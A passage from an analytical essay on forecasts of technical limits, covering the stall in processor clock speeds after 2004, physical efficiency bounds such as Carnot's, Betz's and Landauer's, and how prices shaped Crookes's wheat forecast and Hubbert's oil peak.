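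None of these reasons concerns heat. Yet according to the next page of the same chapter, processors designed in the existing way would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 20 times over by 2016, the end of the roadmap's period. The document thus combined a 28.8 GHz clock for 2016 with a calculation suggesting that the chip would be too expensive to cool. The chapter called for remedies such as parallel cores and circuits that switch off when idle, but the figures in the frequency table were based on the assumption that these would work.

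The forecast also made the power problem worse. According to the chapter, engineers had treated past clock trends as requirements for how fast future transistors should switch. Meeting those requirements took lower threshold voltages and thinner insulators, which increased leakage.

Kahng's slides include a more cautious scenario from the previous year, labelled as without innovation, in which frequency doubled only every six years after 2005. Actual frequency grew more slowly than that.

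### The cancellations of 2004

For three years the roadmap's numbers were nearly right. But in May 2004 Intel cancelled two processors in development, Tejas and Jayhawk, and said it would put two cores (complete processing units) on a chip instead of making a single core faster. The New York Times article *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) reported that Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, told the newspaper that "classical scaling is dead".

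According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004), Intel next abandoned the 4 GHz Pentium 4, in October 2004. It had planned to sell the chip by the end of that year, but in August postponed it to early 2005. The magazine blamed the cancellation on heat from rising leakage currents, and added that processors had become so fast that they wasted many clock cycles waiting for data from memory.

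In November 2004 Intel introduced a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4, about 5 percent short of the roadmap's figure for the year. Ten years later its Core i7-4790K ran at 4.0 GHz, or 4.4 GHz in short bursts, as Semiconductor Engineering reports. The newer chip had about eleven times as many transistors and used less power, 88 watts compared with 115. Some of IBM's server processors ran at about 5 GHz.

Desktop chips of the mid-2020s reach about 6 GHz, and only in bursts on a few cores. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, released in 2024, peaks at 6.2 GHz, 1.6 times the frequency of the 2004 Pentium. At the old rate of doubling, frequency would have risen a hundredfold or more in those twenty years. Enthusiasts have pushed such chips past 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium, so the transistors can switch faster, but buyers don't want to pay for that cooling.

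### What the roadmap's writers knew

The next full edition after the cancellations raised the frequency forecast. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) lowered the floor on the clock period from 16 delays to 12, which makes the clock a third faster for the same transistors, and still had frequency rising with transistor speed, at about 17 percent a year. The roadmap's design group did not cut this growth rate until 2007. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) gives the new rate as 8 percent, with the power of a high-performance chip flat at 198 watts from 2008 onwards. The 2001 edition had set a target of 0.7 volts for 2007. The 2007 edition replaced this with 1.1 volts and listed nothing below 0.65 volts for high-performance chips, even in 2022.

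The corrected forecast was still much too high. It started from 4.7 GHz in 2007, and growth of 8 percent a year from there gives about 15 GHz in 2022, when the fastest desktop chips ran at just under 6 GHz.

Sebastian Nickel compared editions of the ITRS and wrote to people in the industry for *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong. He found it puzzling that maximum power was not listed among the reasons for slower clocks until 2007. But the 2007 paragraph he quotes seems to contradict this. It lists four reasons "noted in the 2001 ITRS", including "thermal envelopes imposed by affordable packaging", which means limits on how much heat a reasonably priced chip package can shed.

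The 2001 chapter gives only the three reasons described above, none of which is heat, so the 2007 paragraph wrongly attributes the thermal reason to it. Nickel is right that a cap on the chip's total power first shaped the frequency forecast in 2007. But heat was among the reasons by 2005, when the ITRS chapter used it as an argument against very deep pipelines, and the warning about exceeding package limits twentyfold had been in print since 2001.

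One defence of the roadmap is that its figures were targets. The reports stated this themselves, and Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's built-in tensions. A roadmap tells the suppliers of machines and materials what chipmakers will need from them. If the target is too high, some research money goes to waste, but if it is too low, the whole industry may slow down for no reason. Nickel put the question to Dennard, who replied that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", and added: "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years or so.)

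Dennard had a point, given how often experts had wrongly announced the end of optical lithography. The defence explains why the numbers were ambitious, but not why the chapter set a clock target without regard to the power limit it had calculated, or why the 2005 edition raised the target after Intel had given up on 4 GHz. Anyone who used the table as a forecast, for example to plan software that needed a 10 GHz processor, was badly misled, whatever its writers had intended.

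The physics was known by 1974, when Dennard's paper warned that leakage below the threshold "does not scale as desired". In 1995 Dennard, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. According to Nickel, they concluded that leakage would stay fairly unproblematic until then. Clock frequency stopped rising in 2004, but the guidelines had not predicted this; 2004 was just the last year they covered. ITRS (2001) states that any industry relying solely on the evolution of its technology must eventually reach fundamental limits, but the remark is not specific to processors and gives no level or date.

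These people predicted a limit on power, and Borkar gave its level and an approximate date, but none of them forecast that clock frequency would stall near 4 GHz. The stall followed from the power limit once voltage stopped falling, though it also depended on what chipmakers chose to sacrifice. Clock frequency is therefore a weaker example of a predicted limit than its reputation suggests.

### Many cores instead of a faster one

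The 2001 roadmap was much better at predicting what came next. It projected that processors would contain several cores and that the number would double with each generation. As one of its footnotes explains, a core at half the frequency and half the voltage uses 0.5 × 0.5² = one eighth of the power, so two of them do the same total work as the original core for a quarter of the power.

That example overstates the savings because it halves the voltage, which became difficult to do. If the voltage cannot fall, two half-speed cores use as much power as one full-speed core. In practice, a core with a slower clock can run at a somewhat lower voltage. If engineers reduce clock speed and voltage by 15 percent each, each core uses 0.85³ = 0.61 of the power, and two cores do 1.7 times the work for about 1.2 times the power.

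Adding cores also made better use of the extra transistors. According to a rule of thumb named after Fred Pollack of Intel, a new, more complex core takes two to three times the area of its predecessor but performs only about 1.5 times as well. Two copies of the old core would fit in the same space and could do twice the work.

By the end of the 2000s, the standard plan was to add cores while raising clock speed only slowly. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009) assumes that chips for network equipment will gain 40 percent more cores a year while each core's clock speeds up by 5 percent. Over ten years, that gives 29 times as many cores, each running 1.6 times as fast. These cores alone would not perform well enough within a limit of 30 watts, so the plan added accelerators, which are circuits built for a single task. Accelerators save power because they do not have to fetch and decode general instructions.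 Markov cites a specialised circuit that decodes video 500 times more efficiently than a general-purpose processor.

Heat limits parallel chips too. If each generation has more transistors than the power budget can run, some of them have to stay switched off, which engineers call dark silicon. In 2014 Markov wrote that this effect would soon leave 99 percent of a chip switched off, and noted that executives at Microsoft and IBM had declared the era of multicore processors over. The declaration was premature, at least for servers, since AMD began selling a processor with 192 cores in 2024.

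More cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the basic argument in 1967. Suppose a share p of a program's running time can be split evenly among N cores and the rest must run on one core. The program then speeds up by a factor of

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95 percent of a program can run in parallel, 64 cores give a speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.0148), or about 15. Adding more cores would raise the speedup toward a limit of 20, because the remaining 5 percent takes as long as before. A faster clock, by contrast, had sped up every part of a program without any effort from the programmer.

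Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger jobs, such as a weather simulation on a finer grid, and that the part that can be split among processors often grows while the rest hardly changes. Graphics, scientific simulation and the training of AI models fit this pattern, so throughput on such work kept growing quickly after 2004. Designers could still speed up work that has to run one step after another by improving cores and enlarging on-chip memories, but these gains came much more slowly than the old doublings.

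## Which limits set by physical law have held, and how did performance improve beneath them?

Thermal physics limits how low a transistor's threshold voltage can go, and it also limits the efficiency of every heat engine. Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, argued in 1824 that an engine's maximum efficiency depends only on temperature. Nobody has built an engine that exceeds this limit, but power stations have become much more efficient. Thomas Edison's first station converted 2.5 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity in 1882, according to Hirsh and Sovacool in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, and the best stations now convert 64 percent.

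### Carnot's bound

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. Heat Q leaving a body at temperature T carries away entropy equal to Q/T, and by the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall. An engine that takes in heat Q_hot must therefore pass on enough heat, Q_cold, to make Q_cold/T_cold at least as large as Q_hot/T_hot. Only the difference between the two amounts of heat can become work, so the efficiency cannot exceed

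1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). For steam at 540°C and surroundings at 15°C, this gives 1 − 288/813, or 65 percent. For a gas turbine running at 1,600°C, it gives 1 − 288/1,873, or 85 percent.

Real steam stations fall well short of this. Gülen, in *Steam Turbine*, traces the losses in a modern coal-fired design whose steam reaches 595°C, for which Carnot's formula gives 67 percent. Most of the heat goes into the water before it gets that hot, at an average of about 400°C, and this lowers the ceiling to 57 percent. Friction, leaks and the power for the pumps leave 82 percent of that. The boiler captures 92 percent of the fuel's heat, and other equipment uses 2 percent of the output:

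0.57 × 0.82 × 0.92 × 0.98 = 0.42

An even bigger loss occurs before the steam reaches the turbine. The flame in the boiler burns at about 2,000°C, for which Carnot's formula gives a maximum efficiency of 87 percent. Using that flame to make steam at 595°C lowers the maximum by 20 percentage points.

### Why steam levelled off near 40 percent

The strength of boiler steel limits how hot the steam can get. Heat reaches the water through the wall of a boiler tube, so the tube is hotter than the steam inside it, and it must also withstand about 250 atmospheres of pressure. Hot metal under load slowly stretches, which engineers call creep, and the tube eventually bursts. EPRI (2015), the research institute of the American electricity industry, plotted the stress that would rupture various alloys after 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. Every alloy weakens as the temperature rises, and only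 expensive nickel alloys remain strong enough much above 650°C.

*Advanced Ultrasupercritical Update* (Phillips, 2016) reports that the temperature of steam entering American turbines rose from 315°C in 1920 to between 538 and 600°C in the 1960s. The efficiency of American coal plants climbed quickly until 1960 and has been flat since the 1960s. *Forward into the Past* (1992), a study of almost all American fossil-fuelled capacity from 1948 to 1987, found rapid gains in fuel efficiency until the late 1960s. The average may have kept rising for a while after the best plants levelled off, because utilities were still replacing old ones.

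Utilities tried to go further. The Eddystone 1 plant in Pennsylvania opened in 1959 with a design temperature of 649°C, but its owner later ran it about 40 degrees cooler because of trouble with the metal. The special steels in such plants expanded a lot when heated, and thick parts cracked during startups and shutdowns. Hirsh and Sovacool call what followed "technological stasis." The best plants reached about 40 percent efficiency, against an average of about 33, but they broke down so often that managers stopped ordering them and chose less efficient, more dependable ones. Going from 40 to 42 percent cuts a plant's fuel use by about 5 percent, and a few extra weeks out of service each year can easily cost more than that saves.

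The plateau has lasted in the United States. The John W. Turk plant in Arkansas, which Gülen calls the country's most efficient of its type, opened in 2012 and uses 8,730 British thermal units of fuel per kilowatt-hour, an efficiency of 39 percent. (The European convention would give 42 percent, because it leaves out the heat that the water vapour in the exhaust could release by condensing.) If the 40 percent of the 1960s was calculated by the American convention, efficiency did not improve in half a century.

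Elsewhere engineers reached somewhat higher efficiencies. Nordjylland 3, a Danish plant from 1998, reaches 47 percent on the European convention, helped by cold seawater and steam reheated twice in the boiler. The builders of a newer Chinese plant at Pingshan claim about 49 percent. Gülen calculates that steam at 700°C would raise efficiency to 51 percent, but expects further small gains to cost far too much.

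In 1975 the physicists Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn calculated that an idealised engine delivering as much power as possible has an efficiency of 1 − √(T_cold/T_hot). Designers can exceed this efficiency by putting fuel savings ahead of power, but they cannot exceed Carnot's limit. For steam at 540°C the formula gives 40.5 percent, which seems to explain the plateau without reference to steel. For Nordjylland's 582°C it gives about 42 percent, but the plant's efficiency is 5 points higher.

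### Combined cycles

A gas turbine burns its fuel in compressed air, and the hot gas pushes on the blades. Since no heat has to pass through a wall to reach the gas, the metal can be much cooler than the gas. Engineers blow air through hollow blades and out of small holes to cover the surface in a cooler film. They also coat the blades with ceramic and cast each one as a single crystal of nickel alloy. Gülen (2021), in *Gas Turbines*, reports an inlet temperature of about 760°C and an efficiency of 14.7 percent for the German Jumo 004 jet engine of 1943. The largest turbines in 2021 ran above 1,600°C and reached an efficiency of about 44 percent.

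The exhaust of such a turbine leaves at about 650°C, hotter than the steam in nearly any steam station. In a combined-cycle plant it goes to a boiler that feeds a steam turbine, so the total efficiency is

η_gas + (1 − η_gas) × η_steam

where η_steam is the share of the exhaust heat that the steam side turns into electricity. A gas turbine at 40 percent and a steam side at 37 percent give 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.37 = 0.62. With Gülen's figures for the best current equipment, 44 and 38.3 percent, the sum is 65.4 percent, and the plant's own consumption brings it down to about 64.4.

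That is very close to the record of 64.18 percent, which Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* credits to Siemens Energy at Keadby 2 in Lincolnshire, England. The result was verified in May 2024, and Modern Power Systems reports that it comes from tests at the site, corrected to standard conditions. Earlier records also came with qualifications. Irsching in Germany reached 60.75 percent in 2011 using cold water from the Danube for cooling, and the 63.08 percent at Nishi Nagoya in Japan in 2018 excluded the plant's own power consumption.

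Efficiency in everyday operation is lower. Gülen put the best plants at around 57 percent and the American gas fleet as a whole at barely 47 percent. POWER reported in May 2026 that a new plant at Kırklareli in Türkiye should exceed 63 percent. ASME's *The New Dawn of Turbomachinery* still gives 25 to 40 percent as typical for steam turbines alone.

Gülen also places the present gas-turbine cycle near the end of its S-curve. He thinks that reaching 70 percent efficiency will take a new cycle, in which the fuel burns in a closed volume so that the pressure rises during combustion. The next few decades could test this, though he gives no date. Carnot's bound doesn't help in judging the forecast, because 70 percent is well below the 85 percent it allows.

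### Fuel cells

A fuel cell combines hydrogen and oxygen without burning them. The electrons travel from one gas to the other through an external wire and do work on the way. Because the cell never turns the fuel's energy into heat first, Carnot's formula does not apply, but the second law still does. The maximum efficiency is

ΔG / ΔH

where ΔH is the total energy that the reaction releases and ΔG, the free energy, is the part that can become work. For hydrogen at 25°C the values are 237 and 286 kilojoules per mole, which gives 83 percent. The other 17 percent has to leave as heat, because two gases are turning into a liquid with much less entropy. For a cell that oxidised solid carbon, the ratio would be slightly above 100 percent, since the reaction would draw in a little heat from its surroundings.

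A hydrogen fuel cell has a theoretical voltage of 1.23 volts but typically runs at around 0.7, because its voltage falls as it delivers more current. At 0.7 volts, it is about 47 percent efficient. Commercial high-temperature cells running on natural gas reach 60 percent or slightly more when new, which is no better than the largest combined-cycle plants. The cells reach that efficiency at a few hundred kilowatts, compared with several hundred megawatts for the plants, but they wear out sooner and cost more.

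### The Shockley–Queisser limit for solar cells

A solar cell contains a semiconductor with a fixed band gap, the least energy that can free an electron to carry current. A photon, or packet of light, with less energy than the gap passes through. A photon with more energy frees a single electron, and the excess is lost as heat. In silicon, whose gap is 1.1 electronvolts, a green photon of 2.5 electronvolts wastes at least 1.4 electronvolts. A wider gap wastes less energy from each absorbed photon but lets more photons through. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser worked out the efficiency limit set by this trade-off and by the unavoidable loss from electrons that fall back and emit light. For standard sunlight, the limit is 33.7 percent, at a band gap of about 1.34 electronvolts.

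By 2025 the best single-junction solar cell, made of gallium arsenide, had reached an efficiency of 29.1 percent. Silicon cells had reached 27.8 percent. Their limit is lower, about 29.4 percent, because freed electrons in silicon also lose energy in collisions with each other.

Shockley and Queisser's 1961 calculation assumes one junction, one freed electron per photon and unconcentrated sunlight. Engineers had already proposed stacking cells. In a tandem cell, the upper layer has a wide band gap and absorbs the blue end of the spectrum, while the lower layer absorbs the red light that passes through. The efficiency limit for two layers is roughly 45 percent. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi reported 34.85 percent for a layer of perovskite, a cheap crystalline material, on top of silicon, which is more than any single-junction cell could achieve under the 1961 assumptions. The Fraunhofer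 Institute in Germany reached 47.6 percent in 2022 with four layers under strongly concentrated light. Shockley and Queisser's analysis still applies to each layer.

Higher efficiency accounts for only a small part of the fall in solar power's cost. Since the 1970s the price of panels has fallen more than a hundredfold, while their efficiency has roughly doubled.

### Abbe's limit for microscopes

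Ernst Abbe, who designed microscopes for the Zeiss company in Jena, published the limit on their resolution in 1873:

d = wavelength / (2 × NA)

Here d is the smallest spacing the microscope can show, and NA is the numerical aperture, as in lithography. With green light of 500 nanometres and an aperture of 1.4, d is about 180 nanometres. Most viruses are smaller than that, and proteins are far smaller.

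Biologists often attach fluorescent dyes to the parts of a cell they want to see, and Abbe's formula applies when all the dye glows at once. In 1994 Stefan Hell proposed switching some of it off. One beam makes the dye glow, and a second, ring-shaped beam suppresses the glow everywhere except in the middle. The ring itself is as blurred as Abbe's formula requires, but making it brighter shrinks the spot that still glows:

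d = wavelength / (2 × NA × √(1 + I/I_s))

I is the brightness of the ring, and I_s is the brightness that switches off half the dye. If I is 100 times I_s, the 180 nanometres shrink to 18.

In 2006, Eric Betzig and his colleagues demonstrated a different approach, letting only a few molecules glow at a time so that their blurred images did not overlap, then calculating the centre of each blur. The error in the centre is about σ/√N, where σ is the spread of the blur and N is the number of photons collected. With a spread of 100 nanometres, 10,000 photons fix the position to about 1 nanometre. Repeating this for thousands of molecules builds up a picture. Hell, Betzig and William Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2023, a group in Munich distinguished points on a DNA strand that were less than a nanometre apart.

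These methods take time and need dyes that can be switched on and off. An ordinary light microscope still resolves details in an unstained cell only down to about 200 nanometres. Electron microscopes had resolved finer detail decades earlier by using a much shorter wavelength, though not in living cells.

### The Betz limit for wind turbines

A wind turbine that took all the energy out of the wind would bring the air to a halt, and no more air could get through. Albert Betz, a German physicist, published the best compromise in 1920. Suppose that the wind approaches at speed v and leaves at speed r × v. It crosses the rotor at the average of the two speeds, so the share of the wind's power that the rotor captures is

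½ × (1 + r) × (1 − r²)

An ideal wind turbine captures a fraction ½(1 + r)(1 − r²) of the power in the wind that would otherwise pass through its rotor area, where r is the wind speed far behind the rotor divided by the speed ahead of it. This fraction is largest when r is one third, and then equals ½ × 4/3 × 8/9 = 16/27, or 59.3 percent. Good modern rotors reach 45 to 50 percent at their best wind speed.

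Betz's law limits the share of the wind's power that a rotor can capture, but not the area the rotor sweeps. In the early 1980s a typical Danish turbine had a rotor 15 metres across and a 55-kilowatt generator. In 2025 China's Dongfang Electric put up a prototype with a rotor about 310 metres across and a 26-megawatt generator. The power rating grew about 470-fold and the swept area about 430-fold, so size accounts for nearly all of the increase. Taller turbines are also exposed to faster wind, and because power rises with the cube of wind speed, 10 percent more speed gives 33 percent more power.

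A funnel-shaped duct around a wind turbine's rotor draws in more air, so the output can exceed 16/27 of the wind power passing through an area the size of the rotor. Inventors have sometimes claimed that such ducts beat the Betz limit, but the advantage largely disappears when the output is measured against the area of the duct's wide end. Longer blades have generally been a cheaper way to catch the same wind.

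### Tight and loose limits

Tandem cells and super-resolution microscopes got past earlier limits without breaking the underlying laws, because engineers changed what those laws were applied to. Heat engines fit this pattern less well, since turbine designers stayed under Carnot's bound and raised T_hot, which the formula had always allowed. The pattern is also of little use for forecasting, because every success in getting past a limit counts as a change in what the law applies to, so no outcome could contradict it. It would help only if someone could name the change beforehand. That was possible for solar cells in 1961, but for microscopes, nobody in 1873 could have foreseen switchable dyes.

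The gap between practice and the limit is easier to measure. Markov calls a limit tight if practice comes close to it and loose if the limit is too far away to matter.

| Bound | Level | Reached in practice | Practice relative to bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carnot, at 1,600°C | 85% | 64% | about 3/4 |
| Shockley–Queisser, one junction | 33.7% | 29.1% | about 6/7 |
| Betz | 59.3% | about 50% | about 5/6 |
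| Landauer, energy per erased bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules | 10,000 times above |
| Lloyd, operations per second for 1 kg | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | about 10¹⁶ | 10³⁴ times below |

In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM derived the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves only one possibility, which lowers its entropy by k × ln 2. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so erasing the bit releases at least kT × ln 2 of heat. Markov puts this minimum at 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and notes that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012. He describes chips with up to a billion logic gates that used up to 100 watts. If every gate on a billion-gate chip erased one bit at each tick of a 3 GHz clock, Landauer's minimum would be about 9 milliwatts.

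Cooling the chip does not get around Landauer's minimum. At 4 kelvin the minimum falls about 75-fold, but by Carnot's formula even an ideal refrigerator would use as much energy as the cooling saves. Avoiding erasure would work in principle. Markov describes superconducting circuits that erase no information and use less energy than the minimum, but they apparently cannot be scaled up to a useful size.

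Landauer's bound and the 60-millivolt limit that governed transistor leakage both come from thermal energy, kT. The leakage limit helped end the rise in clock frequency in 2004 because chips were already close to it. Landauer's bound has not yet constrained a commercial processor.

In 2000, Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, went further and asked what the laws of physics allow for any one-kilogram computer. Quantum mechanics limits the number of operations per second to 2E/(πħ), where E is the available energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If the computer's whole mass were available as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Such a computer would run at hundreds of millions of degrees. Markov cites estimates that Moore's law could continue for 150 to 600 years before reaching bounds of this kind, while the industry consensus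 in 2014 was that it would last another 10 to 20.

Markov considers reasonably tight limits rare in computing, but he found one in a short 1988 paper by David Fisher. No signal travels faster than light, so in time t a processor can use only the parts of the machine within a distance proportional to t. On a flat chip, the number of those parts grows as t², and each can perform about t steps, for a total of about t³. A job of T steps therefore takes at least on the order of the cube root of T time units, however many processors the machine has. For a trillion steps, that is about 10,000 time units, ignoring constant factors. If engineers stack circuits in three dimensions, the cube root becomes a fourth root and the minimum drops to about 1,000. That gain requires the number of layers to keep growing with the size of the job, so a chip with two or three layers is still subject to the cube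 root.

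## When does economic incentive bring a wall down, and when does it keep one standing?

American utilities stopped ordering more efficient steam plants in the 1960s, when efficiency was still well below Carnot's limit, because the fuel saved was worth less than the running time lost. Money can affect a predicted limit in three ways. It can fund a search that finds a way past the limit. High prices can make a costly substitute worth using. Buyers can also reject an advance that engineers can already deliver, because the gain isn't worth the price. Nitrogen fertiliser, American oil and supersonic airliners illustrate these effects, and the oil case includes a decade in which high prices failed to overcome the limit.

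### Crookes and the wheat shortage of 1931

In September 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the world was about to run short of wheat. His *Address of the President before the British Association* put the number of people who lived on wheat bread, most of them of European descent, at 371 million in 1871 and 516.5 million in 1898. By 1898 they needed 2,324 million bushels a year (a bushel of wheat weighs about 27 kilograms), but the latest harvest came to 1,921 million. Grain left over from earlier years had hidden most of the gap.

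Crookes went through the wheat-growing countries one by one, looking for spare land. He thought that American farmers had used up their prairie and that Siberian summers were too short. He also thought people overrated Canada, where the wheat area had grown by less than 500,000 acres since 1884. In all he allowed for 100 million acres on top of the existing 163 million. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, they would feed the growing population until 1931.

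After that, the extra wheat would have to come from higher yields. Crookes expected demand to reach 3,260 million bushels in thirty years, so the existing 163 million acres would have to produce 20 bushels each. Nitrogen fertiliser could achieve that. On a test field at Rothamsted in England, wheat averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without fertiliser. Over the next thirteen years, with 560 pounds of sodium nitrate per acre and some other minerals, it averaged 36.4. Each extra bushel therefore took about 23 pounds of nitrate, and adding 7.3 bushels an acre everywhere would take about 12 million tons a year. The only large source of nitrate was a strip of desert in Chile, which exported about 1.2 million tons. On a generous estimate, the deposits would last fifty years at a million tons a year, or about four years at 12 million.

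Crookes also proposed a solution, which was to make nitrate from the nitrogen in air. Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat cannot use it until it is "fixed", or combined with other elements. He had shown in 1892 that a strong electric current makes air burn, which produces nitric acid. From an experiment by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, he calculated that making a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. He estimated the cost at £26 a ton with electricity from steam engines and £5 with electricity from Niagara Falls, while Chilean nitrate sold for £7 10s.

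He added that Niagara alone could power the production of all 12 million tons, but his own figures contradict this. At 14,000 kilowatt-hours a ton, production would take 168 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 19 million kilowatts running continuously. The power stations at Niagara today have a capacity of about 5 million kilowatts. A Norwegian company did make nitrate with electric arcs and cheap water power from 1905, but the method used too much energy to supply fertiliser for the world's wheat.

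The process that succeeded has no arc. Fritz Haber, a German chemist, combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen gives off heat and turns four molecules of gas into two, so low temperature and high pressure favour ammonia. But the reaction is far too slow to be useful at low temperature, so Haber settled on 500 to 600°C and nearly 200 atmospheres, with a catalyst to speed it up. Only a small part of the gas turned into ammonia on each pass, so he condensed the ammonia out and recycled the rest. He demonstrated this in 1909. The chemical company BASF assigned Carl Bosch to turn it into a factory process. His colleagues tested thousands of catalysts, and Bosch had to redesign the reactors because hot hydrogen pulled the carbon out of the steel and made it crack. BASF opened its first plant, at Oppau, in 1913.

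BASF could justify paying for this search because the product already had a large market and a known price to beat. During the war, the German government became a customer that cared much less about price. Britain's blockade had cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, which it needed for explosives as well as crops, and the government helped pay for a far bigger plant. Crookes's warning probably did not start the search, since he said himself that chemists had been trying to fix nitrogen for years.

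The wheat shortage that Crookes predicted never came. In 1931 the world had so much wheat that prices had collapsed, and synthetic nitrogen was not the main reason. Crookes had underestimated how much land could grow wheat. Canadian farmers alone were growing it on about 26 million acres by then, helped by railways and by Marquis, a variety that ripened about a week earlier than the old ones. Crookes expected British farmers to get better yields if wheat became more expensive, but he left this effect out of his world total, where he treated the amount of usable land as fixed by geography.

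Farmers began to use synthetic nitrogen on a large scale only after the Second World War, and by common estimates it now helps feed nearly half the world's people. Crookes's wall therefore fell twice, first when farmers kept the old method going past his date by ploughing more land, and again when they overcame the limit on natural nitrogen with the synthetic supply he had recommended. His audience had good reason to trust his forecast about land more than his forecast about chemistry, but the one about chemistry proved more accurate.

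### Hubbert's peak

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, also left price out when he forecast American oil production. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, reasoned that the output of any finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. If P is production per year, the area under its curve is the total amount that people ever extract:

L = ∫ P dt

An estimate of L limits the range of plausible curves a forecaster can draw. American oil production grew by 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930 and more slowly after that. By the end of 1955, companies had extracted about 53 billion barrels, half of them in the previous sixteen years.

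For L, the total amount of recoverable oil, Hubbert began with a colleague's estimate of 110 billion barrels under American land. He raised it to 130 billion because recovery had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. He then drew the curve on a grid in which each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels. With a total of 150 billion, the curve could cover six rectangles, and past production already covered two. Output was still rising, and the other four rectangles also had to cover a long decline, so the peak had to come in about 1965. In case his figure was too low, Hubbert repeated the exercise with 200 billion, and the peak moved only to about 1970.

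The short delay is the method's greatest strength. Fifty billion barrels was about twenty years of production at the 1955 rate, but it extended growth by only five years. With more oil to extract, production rises to a higher peak, so companies use up the extra oil faster, and they extract much of it during the decline.

Hubbert later found a way to estimate L from production itself, as Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* explains. He assumed that cumulative production Q follows the logistic S-curve, so that

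P / Q = k × (1 − Q / L)

On a graph of P/Q against Q, this is a straight line that reaches zero when Q equals L. Production peaks when half the oil is gone, at a rate of kL/4. The straight line removes the need to guess the total, but only if production follows a logistic curve and no new source of oil starts a second one.

American oil output peaked in November 1970 at 10 million barrels a day. Hubbert's own estimate of total recoverable oil, 150 billion barrels, had implied a peak in 1965. The correct date came from a larger total of 200 billion, which he used to test his calculations. AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, describes the additional 50 billion barrels as arbitrary. Even with the larger total, Hubbert underestimated the height of the peak. He forecast 3 billion barrels a year, while Oil & Gas Journal gives 3.5 billion for 1970.

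Hubbert's opponents made worse forecasts than he did. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* describes his long conflict with Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey, who became its director in 1971. According to Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*, McKelvey in 1962 called a total of 590 billion barrels conservative because it assumed companies would recover only half the oil in the ground, when he thought 75 to 85 percent was probably reasonable. Anyone who planned around that total would have been unprepared when US oil production peaked in 1970.

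### What Hubbert assumed, and what high prices changed

Hubbert defined his total as the oil that companies could extract "by methods now in use", which then left about two thirds of the oil underground. He expected recovery to improve, but too slowly to move the peak, and thought the improvement would mostly make the later decline more gradual. His calculation did not include price, so in effect he assumed that no likely price would bring in a large new source of crude oil before the peak.

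He counted other fuels separately, including oil shale, from which he thought Americans might get a trillion barrels. Oil shale is not the source of today's shale oil. It contains a solid that producers must heat to make oil, while shale oil is already liquid and sits in rock too dense for it to flow through. He said that a peak in crude oil production need not leave the country without liquid fuel.

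The next fifteen years severely tested his assumption about price. Imported oil cost about $3 a barrel in 1972 and more than $30 in 1980. Companies responded with the biggest drilling boom in American history, running over 4,500 rigs by the end of 1981, compared with about 1,000 a decade earlier. Output from the contiguous 48 states still fell by about a quarter between 1970 and 1985. Federal price controls, which lasted until 1981, weakened the incentive, but the drilling shows that it was still strong. The companies were drilling more of the same kind of well in a country they had already searched thoroughly. More money could not buy a method that nobody had yet worked out, which is also a reason for caution about investment in AI.

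Total American oil output reached its low in 2008, at about 5 million barrels a day. By then engineers could get oil out of dense rock. They drilled down, turned the well sideways to follow a thin layer for a mile or more, and pumped in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock and hold the cracks open. Companies had been fracturing vertical wells since 1949. George Mitchell's company spent most of the 1980s and 1990s learning to fracture a gas-bearing shale in Texas profitably, with some help from federal research and tax credits. When oil reached about $100 a barrel, other companies applied the combination of sideways drilling and fracturing to oil.

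High prices probably got shale oil started, but drillers kept it going after prices fell. Oil averaged less than $50 a barrel in 2015 and 2016. Output dipped for about a year, then grew again as companies drilled cheaper and more productive wells. In 2018 annual production passed its 1970 level, and the United States overtook Russia as the largest producer, according to *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports record output of 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025 and forecasts 13.8 million for 2026. JPT (2026), an oil engineers' magazine, reports that the agency expects further growth in 2027 because of higher prices and better shale wells.

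Hubbert's curve still describes the older kind of oilfield fairly well. A logistic curve with a total of 200 billion barrels and a peak of 3 billion a year in 1970 gives about 4 million barrels a day in 2000. Actual output was 5.8 million, of which about 1 million came from Alaska, which was not yet a state when Hubbert wrote. Shale and similar rocks now supply roughly two thirds of American crude. Everything else, including deep-water fields that nobody could reach in 1956, produces about half of what the country did in 1970. The total of 200 billion barrels was too low, since Americans have now extracted about 250 billion.

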